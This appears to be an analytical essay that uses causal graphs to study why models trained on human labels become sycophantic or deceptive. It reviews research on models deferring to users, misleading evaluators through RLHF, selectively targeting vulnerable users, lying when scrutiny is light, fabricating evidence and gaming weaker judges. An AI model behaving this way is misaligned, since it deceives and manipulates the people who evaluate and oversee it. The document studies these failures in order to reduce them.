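*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides some evidence that later training makes models defer more to a user's stated choice. Parikh put 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, to 106 models. Neither option was correct, and Parikh tested each as the stated choice, so a model's own preference between them cancelled out. Saying "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better choice raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. Parikh also tested intermediate versions of four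 openly published models. Training after the initial text-prediction stage increased deference in all four. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect grew from 19 points to 42 during direct preference optimisation, a stage that trains on comparisons between a better and a worse response.

In the same study, the results depended heavily on wording. Many recent models resist a user who seeks agreement by asking "Luna is the better choice, right?" GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often with this than with the neutral question, but 48 points *more* often after "I've settled on Luna". Parikh suggests that developers may have trained newer models against requests phrased in roughly the first way, in which case a test with fixed wording would make the problem look solved while the models still gave way to other phrasings.

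Models seem easier to sway when they are uncertain. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) compared matched prompts with and without a user's false belief. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek switched from a correct answer to the user's wrong one most often, at a rate of 12.1%. With reasoning switched on, answers that had been uncertain changed to the user's wrong answer 56.1% of the time for Qwen and 39.8% for Doubao.

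More capable models are not reliably better at resisting misleading suggestions. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability exercises containing such suggestions and found that how well a model resisted them was only weakly related to how well it reasoned without them. The most damaging suggestions came with a justification taken from another model's wrong answer. One would expect something like this from the graph, because reading the private evidence better gives an answerer no extra reason to resist the label it expects.

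Scores from different tests are hard to compare, partly because the tests count different things as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that SycEval, a widely used test, counts any change in correctness after a challenge, including a change from wrong to right. By that measure, all 56 answers that changed in the program example would count as sycophantic, including the 8 that became true.

### Making the answer ignore the stated view

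The simplest remedy is to withhold the statement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes a user who recommends neutral questions because then "GPT can't predict what you want to hear". Withholding the statement deletes the link S→D and restores the original graph, provided that nothing else in the prompt reveals the opinion. This is hard to ensure, because a person's tone or choice of words can also reveal what they think.

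*Counterfactual data augmentation* keeps the statement in the prompt but makes it uninformative. Developers include each question several times with different stated views and the same target answer. The result depends on where that target comes from. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) summarises the method of Wei and colleagues, who used benchmark questions with known answers. On those questions, the label comes from the facts instead of the labeler's belief, so honest answers get the maximum score. For the broken programs that pass their tests, the developers have only the engineer's label. If they show every program with both statements and keep that label, the statement no longer helps predict it. The highest-scoring policy is then to answer according to the tests, which matches 86% of the labels.

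*Consistency training* does without outside targets. Irpan and colleagues pair a clean question with a "wrapped" version in which the user favours a wrong answer. In one method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean question, and its developers then train it to give the same response to the wrapped one. The other, activation consistency training (ACT), works on the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. It minimises

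average over t and l of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the activation at word position t and layer l in the model under training, and h₀ is the corresponding activation in the original model. The average covers only the stretch of text at the end that both prompts share.

Before training with ACT, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They ran a small model, Gemma 2 2B, on wrapped questions and overwrote its activations with those from the clean versions. It then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Training produced part of that gain in the same model, and similar gains in three larger ones.

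| Model | Avoids the user's wrong answer, before training | After BCT | After ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Accuracy on the clean questions never fell by more than 2.5 points. The effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, was small, and for ACT it was within the margin of error.

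Consistency training extends whatever the model already does on clean prompts to other prompts. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make a model consistently unsafe, and they avoided it by keeping only prompts on which the original behaviour was safe. In the program example, a clean prompt leaves out the engineer's statement. An answerer that learned from the engineers' labels on such prompts would rely on the tests, and consistency training would teach it to rely on them whatever the engineer said. To filter out the bad examples, somebody would have to know which of the passing programs were broken.

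A developer can also build the demand into the reward by deducting λ points for every program on which changing the stated view would change the answer. When the tests pass, deferring to the stated view matches every label, while always saying "sound" matches four in five, so deferring scores lower once λ exceeds 0.2. But an honest answerer and one that answers according to the tests both ignore the stated view, so the penalty never applies to either, and no value of λ can change which of them scores higher.

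| Answerer, with 20% of engineers calling everything broken | Changes its answer with the stated view | Labels matched | Facts matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| repeats the statement | yes | 100% | 80% |
| goes by the tests | no | 86% | 90% |
| honest | no | 80% | 100% |

Removing sycophancy makes the best-scoring answerer ten points more accurate here. But it still simulates the labeler, and it says every broken program that passes its tests is sound. An experiment that varied only the view stated in the prompt would give it a perfect result.

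The same limit applies to a *reward model*, a second network that learns from labels to predict the score and then replaces the labeler during training. According to Irpan and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman penalised a reward model whenever a probe (a simple classifier that reads the network's activations) detected sycophancy. Causal regularisation would require the predicted score of an answer to stay the same when only the stated view changes. A reward model that met this requirement and otherwise fitted the labels as well as possible would predict P(L = d | H = h). For a program that passes, it would give "sound" 0.8 and "broken" 0.2, even if the trace showed a fault.

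Cutting the link can also deprive the answerer of useful information. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the link inside three small open models and found attention heads that carry the user's opinion towards the answer. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Switching off a small set of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B removed most of the sycophancy and barely lowered accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion.

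That accuracy test could not show whether the model had also become less responsive to good advice. Shapira and colleagues tested for this after setting to zero 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers, both in the same model and in Qwen2.5-7B. Sycophancy fell and general performance was preserved, but both models also became less likely to correct a wrong answer when a credible source pointed to the right one. Prompts telling models not to defer to the user had a similar side effect. Among the frontier models, the drops in deference to users and to reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

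## What changes when the labeler reads the answer before judging it?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people read and judge a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers people would approve. In the program example, the engineer would now see the answerer's verdict, and any reasons it gives, before forming an opinion. This adds an arrow from the answer to the labeler's belief, D→B. The score is still 1 when the verdict matches the label, so the engineer approves an answer by entering a matching label.

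The new arrow does not make the trace useful by itself. If the engineer has only the test results and the answer to go on, then

P(L = l | X = x, H = h, D = d) = P(L = l | H = h, D = d),

and the trace is nonrequisite, as before. An invented bug report would convince the engineer exactly as often as a real one with the same wording. The best answer would be whatever text is most persuasive about programs with those test results.

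The analysis changes if the engineer can check what the answer says. A bug report might name an input that crashes the program, and the engineer could run the program on that input. The result depends on the program, so the graph also needs the arrow Y→B. This arrow makes the trace requisite, as it did when the engineer learned the truth directly.

### How scrutiny changes the best answer

When a broken program passes its tests, an honest answerer says "broken" and attaches a bug report, which convinces the engineer 80% of the time. How often the engineer approves a false "sound" depends on how closely they look at the code. The 80% figure, like the earlier ones, is invented.

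| Answer about a broken program that passes | Approved under light scrutiny | Approved under close scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| "broken", with a bug report | 80% | 80% |
| "sound" | 90% | 50% |

The false answer scores higher than the honest one under light scrutiny but lower under close scrutiny. Suppose the engineer approves every correct answer about the other 90% of programs. An honest answerer then scores 98% overall, while an answerer that says "sound" about every program that passes scores 99% under light scrutiny and 95% under close scrutiny. Honesty therefore lowers the score by one point under light scrutiny and raises it by three under close scrutiny, whereas it lowered the score by ten points when the engineer labeled programs without seeing the answers.

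The comparison depends only on the two approval rates. A more articulate answerer could raise the first by writing clearer bug reports, or the second by writing better excuses for suspicious code. Being more articulate therefore favours honesty only if it raises the first rate more than the second.

The engineer doesn't need to study every program closely. If a randomly chosen share q of programs gets close scrutiny, a false "sound" is approved with probability 0.9 − 0.4q, which is less than the 0.8 earned by an honest answer once q exceeds a quarter. But this works only if the answerer can't tell which programs will get close scrutiny. If half of them do and the answerer knows which half, then on the broken programs that pass, it earns 0.80 by always being honest, 0.70 by always lying, and 0.85 by lying only when scrutiny is light.

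Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, observed this kind of selectivity in models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. An audit of randomly chosen conversations would mostly have found good behaviour.

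The calculation also treats the engineer's habits as fixed. An engineer who had been fooled a few times would probably start checking more. Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that a single-decision analysis can go wrong when other agents adapt in this way.

### The control incentive

An *instrumental control incentive*, or control incentive for short, exists when the decision can change the score by way of its effect on some variable. To isolate that effect, Everitt and colleagues use a *nested counterfactual*, written U_{B_d} when the variable is the labeler's belief. It is the score the actual answer would receive if the engineer held the belief that a different answer, d, would have produced. There is a control incentive on B in a given situation if, for every optimal policy,

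E[U_{B_d} | q, x, h] ≠ E[U | q, x, h],

where q, x and h are the question, trace and test results the answerer has seen, and d is some alternative answer.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues suggest imagining two copies of the decision. One copy affects the world only through the belief, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, there is a control incentive.

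Under light scrutiny, the best answer about our broken program is "sound", with an expected score of 0.9. If we keep that answer but give the engineer the belief that the bug report would have produced, the engineer believes the program is broken 80% of the time, and "sound" matches the label only 20% of the time. The expected score drops from 0.9 to 0.2, so the question answerer has a control incentive on the engineer's belief.

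When the engineer scrutinizes the answer closely, the best answer is the bug report, with an expected score of 0.8. If we keep that answer but give the engineer the belief that a false "sound" would have produced, the engineer has only a 50% chance of thinking the program is broken, and the expected score drops to 0.5. The answerer still has a control incentive, although it is now being honest.

A graph admits a control incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through that variable to the score. The path D→B→L→U meets this condition. In the original graph, no path led from D to B, so the answer could not change the score by changing the belief. The requirement that the path continue to the score excludes side effects that have no influence on it. For example, reading bug reports might make the engineer a better programmer, but if this never affected the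 labels, the answerer would have no control incentive on that skill.

*Value of control* drops the requirement that the decision can reach the variable. A variable has positive value of control if the best achievable score would rise when the agent could also choose the mechanism that produces the variable:

max_π E[U] < max_{π, g} E[U_g].

Here π is the policy, and g is a new rule for setting the variable from its usual inputs. Everitt and colleagues proved that a graph admits positive value of control for a variable if and only if the graph's minimal reduction has a directed path from that variable to the score. The belief has such a path, B→L→U, even in the original graph. When a fifth of the engineers called everything broken and the answerer could not tell who they were, its best score was 0.86. If it could have made every engineer believe that every program was sound, it could have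 said "sound" each time and scored 1, even though it would have been right about only 60% of programs. It had no way to make them believe this, so it had no control incentive.

Everitt and colleagues use a content recommender to show why control matters. A recommender rewarded for clicks can benefit from posts that stir up strong emotions, because an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. An answerer could likewise benefit from making its labelers more predictable, whatever they ended up believing.

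*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, an earlier paper by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, applied this kind of analysis to a question-answering system that receives a reward if its answer turns out to be correct. If the system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence and cause the bankruptcy. The answer influences the state of the world, which determines the reward, so the system has what Everitt and colleagues call an intervention incentive on that state. Their definition of this incentive matches the later definition of value of control.

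In that example the answer makes the prediction true by changing the queried fact, whereas in the labeling graph it changes only what somebody believes about the fact, and a broken program stays broken even if engineers approve it. This difference matters for the remedy discussed there, Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle". A coin toss decides whether people read the answer. If they do, the reward is always zero. If nobody reads it, the developers score it against what actually happened. The engineer's company never finds out what was true of its programs, so it can't score answers this way. Hiding the answers would bring back the original labeling graph, with its false labels.

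### Informing and deceiving

A control incentive on the labeler's belief exists whether the best answer is a lie or a bug report, so finding one does not show that training rewards deception. Telling the two apart requires a definition of deception. Ward and colleagues gave one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), which Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

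1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T has a false belief about the proposition.
3. S does not believe the proposition.

They define both belief and intention by behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have been willing to choose a different policy had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

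Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. An army has a 90% chance of being strong. A strong army prefers to defend and a weak one prefers to retreat, but both care more about avoiding an attack. The enemy wants to attack only weak armies, and can see only whether the army defends or retreats. The army's best policy is to defend every time, and the enemy then attacks only if it sees a retreat. When a weak army defends, the enemy wrongly believes it is strong. The army intends to cause this false belief, because it would have retreated if the enemy had been certain not to attack.

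We can apply the same conditions to the engineer's decision to approve an answer. Under light scrutiny, the answerer says "sound" about a program whose trace shows a fault. If approval were guaranteed, it would have no reason to prefer this to an honest answer, so it causes the approval intentionally. The engineer falsely believes the program is sound. The answerer does not believe this, since it has seen that the program is broken and says "sound" regardless. All three conditions hold. The bug report is also meant to win approval, but it produces a true belief, so the second condition fails.

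Removing an agent's influence over its listener removes both kinds of answer. Sahbane and colleagues found that when they did this in a second game, the agent could not learn anything, because telling the other player the truth was also a form of influence.

A system can sacrifice too much of the quality of its work to give evaluators true beliefs about it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF with evaluators who see only part of what a system does. If the policy that looks best to them is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show at least one of two faults relative to the optimal one. "Deceptive inflation" means winning more approval while increasing how much the evaluators overestimate the system. "Overjustification" means doing worse work in order to show the evaluators that the work is good. For example, an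 answerer might polish its bug reports when it could have been finding more bugs.

### Do models trained on approval mislead people?

In most RLHF, a reward model scores the answers during the reinforcement learning stage, and no person reads them. The answer therefore directly influences the reward model's output, but not anyone's beliefs. The model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in the reward model that people would notice at once, or it could learn tricks that also work on people.

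Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with human evaluators. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study. For the passage task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot-comparison site.

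| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. Before RLHF, an incorrect program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, incorrect programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, and they were also harder to read. These are real cases of broken programs that pass their tests, though here the model had written the programs, so its decisions also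 determined whether they were correct.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for these experiments. It cut the passages so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the right answer, and it left the passages out of the reward models' input entirely. The graph therefore had no arrow from the fact to the judge's belief, so the score could depend on how an argument sounded but not on whether it was correct.

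Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, the language model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from access to the full passages.

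They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, in which the software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions. The passage results are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, while the programming results are weakened but not refuted.

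In *RLHS* (2025), participants talked to an assistant, decided whether to buy a product, and rated the assistant, then rated it again once they knew more about what they had chosen. Satisfaction with the assistant trained on immediate feedback dropped significantly between the two ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how different kinds of misleading speech from a model affected buyers' decisions. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful, and checking that each statement in an answer is true would not catch it.

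The larger recent experiments use AI systems as the audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, come closest to directly rewarding control of a belief. Their models played prosecutors in historical London criminal trials, using a fixed list of evidence, and earned a reward for raising an AI juror's stated probability of conviction. With a juror who started at 10%, training increased the smaller model's average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.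 Merely making the juror harder to convince did not discourage fabrication, since the trained model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials against a neutral juror and in nearly all trials against a stubborn one. Close scrutiny encouraged honesty in the program example because it made false answers less convincing than true ones, which stubbornness does not do.

Wei and colleagues also compared 42 persuasion strategies across 8,800 trials. The strategies most strongly associated with a larger shift in belief included misrepresentation, coercive language and false information, but also some legitimate ones, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on whether a strategy was legitimate, and a control incentive likewise applies whether the influence comes from a lie or a bug report.

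Not all the fabrications were deliberate. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, later versions were worse than earlier ones at recognising the same claims as false. They also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than outside it. A model that believes its own fabrication doesn't meet the third condition for deception, but the juror is just as misinformed.

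A judge that can be fooled also becomes less reliable as training goes on. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts matched correctness less and less. An even weaker judge failed sooner. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. But the critic had a control incentive too. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured longer arguments.

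Opposing arguments seem to help human readers too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people accepted were wrong. The share was very high when the explanation only supported the answer, and lowest when it gave arguments both for and against.

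## Can a path-specific objective take the labeler's belief out of the reward?

When a labeler reads an answer before scoring it, the answerer can raise its score by changing what the labeler believes. Close scrutiny and opposing arguments make some false beliefs harder to produce, but the control incentive on the belief remains. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a training objective that still rewards the system for its answer, but not for the answer's effects through the labeler's belief.

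### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment *delicate* if it is subtle and manipulable. It is subtle if designers would find it hard to specify a reward for it, and manipulable if deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs may be an example. The designers of a content recommender would struggle to specify which opinions its users should end up with, so it seems better to give the recommender no incentive to change those opinions.

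A labeler's belief is not subtle in quite this way, since a true belief about a program is clearly better than a false one. It fits another case on the paper's list, in which designers can specify a good reward but cannot enforce it. For example, a system might modify the physical implementation of its reward function, which may then no longer penalise the modification. An answer that convinces the engineer of a falsehood has a similar effect, because the engineer will not mark it down. The paper does not discuss people who label factual questions, so treating the labeler's belief as delicate extends its proposal.

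### Counting the effect along some paths only

A *path-specific effect* is the part of a cause's effect that travels along chosen paths. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, illustrate it with AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. A researcher who suspects that antibiotics interact badly with AZT might ask how the drug would affect survival if it kept all its other effects but patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it.

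A *path-specific objective* trains a system to maximise an effect of this kind. Its designers choose a default action and decide which arrows in the graph count. If more decisions follow, they also assume a policy for making them. Each variable receives the values produced by the system's actual action along the arrows that count, and the values the default action would have produced along the others, with all the random noise held the same. The objective is the resulting utility minus the utility under the default action.

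The labeling graph has one decision, and the arrow to leave out is D→B. If d is the answer and d̄ the default answer, the objective is

U_{d, B_{d̄}} − U_{d̄}.

The first term is the score answer d would get if the engineer held the belief that d̄ would have produced. The second term does not depend on d, so training can omit it. The definition of a control incentive uses the same sort of hypothetical score to detect the incentive, whereas here the score becomes the training target.

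For settings with several time steps, Farquhar and colleagues remove every arrow into the delicate state from the current action, later actions or the rest of the environment. No directed path then leads from the action to the delicate state, so by the path criterion of Everitt and colleagues there can be no control incentive on that state. The objective equals, up to a constant, the ordinary utility calculated with the delicate state at the values it would have had after the default action.

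The effect appears in a small simulated world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary optimal agent pushes the person and takes the short way. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person will stay put, pushing gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way. Its lower return is intended, because the reward function leaves out the harm to the person. If the same behavior were scored with a penalty of 11 for pushing, the ordinary agent's return would be −1 and the other agent's would still be 1.

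The agent does take the short way if the person is already in the river. When it had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, its average return rose to 1.43, because it sometimes barged by accident and then took the short way.

### Which belief to score against

The designers need a value for the delicate state that does not depend on the current action, even indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to choose one.

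| Method | Value given to the delicate state | Applied to the engineer's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | what it would be if a different policy had acted | the belief after somebody else's answer, or after a blank one |
| State baseline | what a rule predicts from the previous state | what engineers usually conclude from such test results |
| Fixed state | what it is now | the belief before the engineer reads the answer |

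They consider the policy baseline the most correct, but it requires a good simulation of how the delicate state would have developed. The other two are heuristics. A state baseline requires some knowledge of how the state usually develops, and a fixed state works if designers can record the current value and expect it to change little.

Everitt and colleagues propose that a recommender learn a model of the user's preferences and then freeze it, so that its recommendations cannot change the model. Freezing a reward model does not have the same effect if the model learned from people who had already read the answers they were judging. Persuasive wording would have influenced their labels, and the frozen model would keep rewarding it.

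In the program example, all three methods give the belief that the tests alone produce, provided the default is a blank answer and the "current" belief is the one the engineer holds after seeing the tests. The developers can obtain that belief without simulating anybody by asking the engineer for a label before showing the answer. This *blind labeling* physically removes the arrow from the answer to the belief.

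This brings back the original labeling graph, in which the answerer has no control incentive on the belief but can still gain from predicting it. The answerer is like the agent with the ice cream. It gains nothing by misleading the engineer, but it does gain when the test suite has already given the engineer a false belief.

### What happens to a good bug report

A broken program can pass its tests. If the engineer saw a blank answer, they would believe the program is sound, so the training scores every answer against the label "sound".

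| Answer about a broken program that passes | Engineer reads it, light scrutiny | Engineer reads it, close scrutiny | Blind label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "broken", with a bug report | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "sound" | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

The bug report is correct, and the engineer could have confirmed it by running the program, but the objective gives it no credit because its only value was in changing the engineer's mind. The reasons given for an answer no longer affect its score, so a careful bug report, an invented one and the bare word "broken" all score 0.

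Over all the programs, honesty again loses ten points. It lost fewer when the engineer read the answers, under either level of scrutiny, so removing the control incentive has increased the penalty for honesty.

Blind labeling does better where answers can persuade regardless of whether they are true. Suppose the answerer could talk the engineer into any verdict about any program. If the engineer read the answers first, every answer would score 1, and training would not discourage false answers, even about the 90% of programs the engineer would have judged correctly alone. With blind labels, the best policy gets those programs right. Blind labeling holds the answerer to the engineer's unaided accuracy, while an answerer whose answers the engineer reads first can end up more or less accurate than that.

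### Leaving out the belief leaves out the fact

In the ice-cream task, the reward comes from the ice cream, so the agent still has a reason to choose a good route once its effect on the person on the path no longer counts. The answerer, however, is scored by comparing its answer with the engineer's belief, so that belief is part of how the reward is defined as well as something the answerer might use to get it. Farquhar and colleagues do not discuss the difficulty this creates, though it follows from their construction in a few lines.

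Let b̄ be the belief used for scoring, chosen without regard to the answer. If the fact is y, the expected score of answer d is

E[U | d, y] = Σ_b P(b̄ = b | y) · P(L = d | B = b).

The last factor does not contain y, because the label depends on the program only through the belief. So the fact can affect the score only through the choice of b̄.

If the developers want to exclude every path through the belief, including those that start at the fact, b̄ can have no connection with the program. P(b̄ = b | y) is then the same for every y, and the fact drops out of the equation. Each answer, "sound" or "broken", earns the same expected score whether the program is sound or broken. An objective of this kind therefore cannot reward truth in the labeling graph, however capable the answerer is.

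For example, the developers could score each answer against the engineer's belief about another program picked at random. That belief is "sound" 70% of the time, so the best policy would be to call every program sound. This policy would score 70% and give the correct answer for 60% of programs, without using the trace or the tests.

Readers found the same kind of failure in an earlier proposal. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised Chris Olah's idea for making an AI system indifferent to events such as someone pressing its shutdown button. One commenter gave the example of a system that should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if it won't. A coin toss, which the system sees, determines whether anyone presses the button. The system should use the result to choose what to make, but it ignores the coin because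 the hypothetical button press in its objective is independent of the toss.

The developers could instead keep the connection between b̄ and the program and exclude only the influence of the answer, as blind labeling does. As in the original graph, the fact then makes no difference to the expected score once the test results are known. True answers earn a reward only to the extent that the engineer's unaided belief is true.

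A path-specific objective can reward truth without relying on the engineer's belief only if the graph has another route from the fact to the score, such as a record of whether the program later crashed. That route must also carry more information than the tests do. A script that scored answers directly against the test results would bypass the engineer's belief, but it would still reward the answer "sound" for every broken program that passes the tests.

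### Scoring one answer after showing another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm for agents that can corrupt their own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that raises every score. The algorithm avoids crediting an action for its influence on the feedback, without hiding that influence from the supervisor. At each step, it draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to evaluate the other, called the query, and only the query's score changes the policy. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default policy is the agent's own.

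The method's guarantee assumes that tampering adds the same amount, c, to the score of every possible query. If δ(k) is the supervisor's true approval of query k and π(k) is the probability that the policy chooses it, the expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The expectation of the product factors into two expectations because the agent draws the query independently of the action that caused c. The last factor is always zero, since raising the probability of some queries lowers the probability of others, so the tampering does not change the average update. In a simulated three-dimensional environment, standard reinforcement learning agents tampered with their feedback, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided tampering and still performed well on the task.

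Persuasion does not satisfy this assumption. An answer that convinces the engineer that a program is sound raises the score of "sound" and lowers the score of "broken". To see what follows, suppose that the engineer reads one answer about a broken program that passes its tests, and that training scores a second answer, drawn independently from the same policy, against the resulting label. Let p be the probability that the policy says "broken" and attaches a bug report. Under light scrutiny, the engineer ends up believing that the program is broken with probability

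0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.7p.

This exceeds one half only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. With training, an answerer that starts above that level would become increasingly honest, while one that starts below it would learn to say "sound" every time. An answer doesn't benefit from its own persuasiveness, but it does benefit from that of similar answers. Under close scrutiny, the probability is 0.5 + 0.3p, so training favours honesty as long as the answerer is at least occasionally honest at first.

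Taylor defined a policy as optimal if it does best when the ignored variable behaves as it would under that policy. Under light scrutiny, three policies meet this definition: always reporting the bug, always saying "sound", and reporting the bug with probability 4/7. The definition gives no reason to prefer the honest one.

Uesato and colleagues explain why decoupling helps by describing a less practical design, in which a human supervisor scores a written proposal before the agent acts on it. The supervisor therefore scores a proposal to press the button before anyone presses it. This would not help against a misleading answer, because the supervisor has to read the proposal, and a question answerer influences its labeler through what the labeler reads.

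### Rewards from a world where the agent behaved safely

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers agents whose users revise the reward function while the agents work. In one of its designs, the agent pursues the reward function that users would have arrived at if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the paper's example, an agent's reward function favours collecting rocks, but its user would change this to diamonds if the agent came by. The safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent works out that the user would have asked for diamonds under that policy, so it collects diamonds.

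Farquhar and colleagues treat this too as a policy baseline. With a blank answer as the safe policy, it amounts to scoring against blind labels. One of the two drawbacks it inherits from the original design is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, if an engineer reads a bug report, runs the program and withdraws the verdict "sound", a blind label leaves out that correction.

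The agent also still has an incentive to find out what the hypothetical reward function would have been. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this is the only reason the agent could have to influence the actual reward function. They often consider this incentive desirable, since the agent is trying to learn its task, but they warn that an agent could pursue it by forcefully interrogating its user. An answerer that talked to the engineer before answering could likewise gain by drawing out the engineer's opinion. It would then be in the same position as an answerer that finds the opinion in its prompt.

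### Influence without an incentive

An agent can do harm without an incentive to, so a path-specific objective makes an agent safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that behaviour aimed at something else is unlikely to have bad side effects. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places with the right force, but survives random fumbling or even use as a mallet.

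They tested what happens without stability in a simulation designed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. Neural networks recommend ten kinds of article to ten types of user. Users return more often after good recommendations and grow more interested in whatever they see. Every so often, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful, which favours recommenders that make their users' tastes predictable. The researchers treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service.

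In 100 runs, each of the three ways of choosing a baseline slowed the drift in preferences, and the policy baseline slowed it slightly more than the other two. Accuracy didn't fall meaningfully, loyalty changed about as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations shifted them somewhat, and accurate recommendations shifted them faster by repeatedly showing people the same topics.

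Something similar could happen with blind labels once people start to use the answerer. It might tell the engineer that a broken program is sound because the tests pass. The engineer already thought so, and the answerer's agreement gives them less reason to look closely. Training did not reward the answerer for making anyone complacent, but the engineer may become complacent anyway. If the engineer then labels the next batch of programs less carefully, the training data get worse too.

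A single example can prove that a state is unstable, but Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. That argument is weaker for an engineer who consults one trusted assistant about every program.

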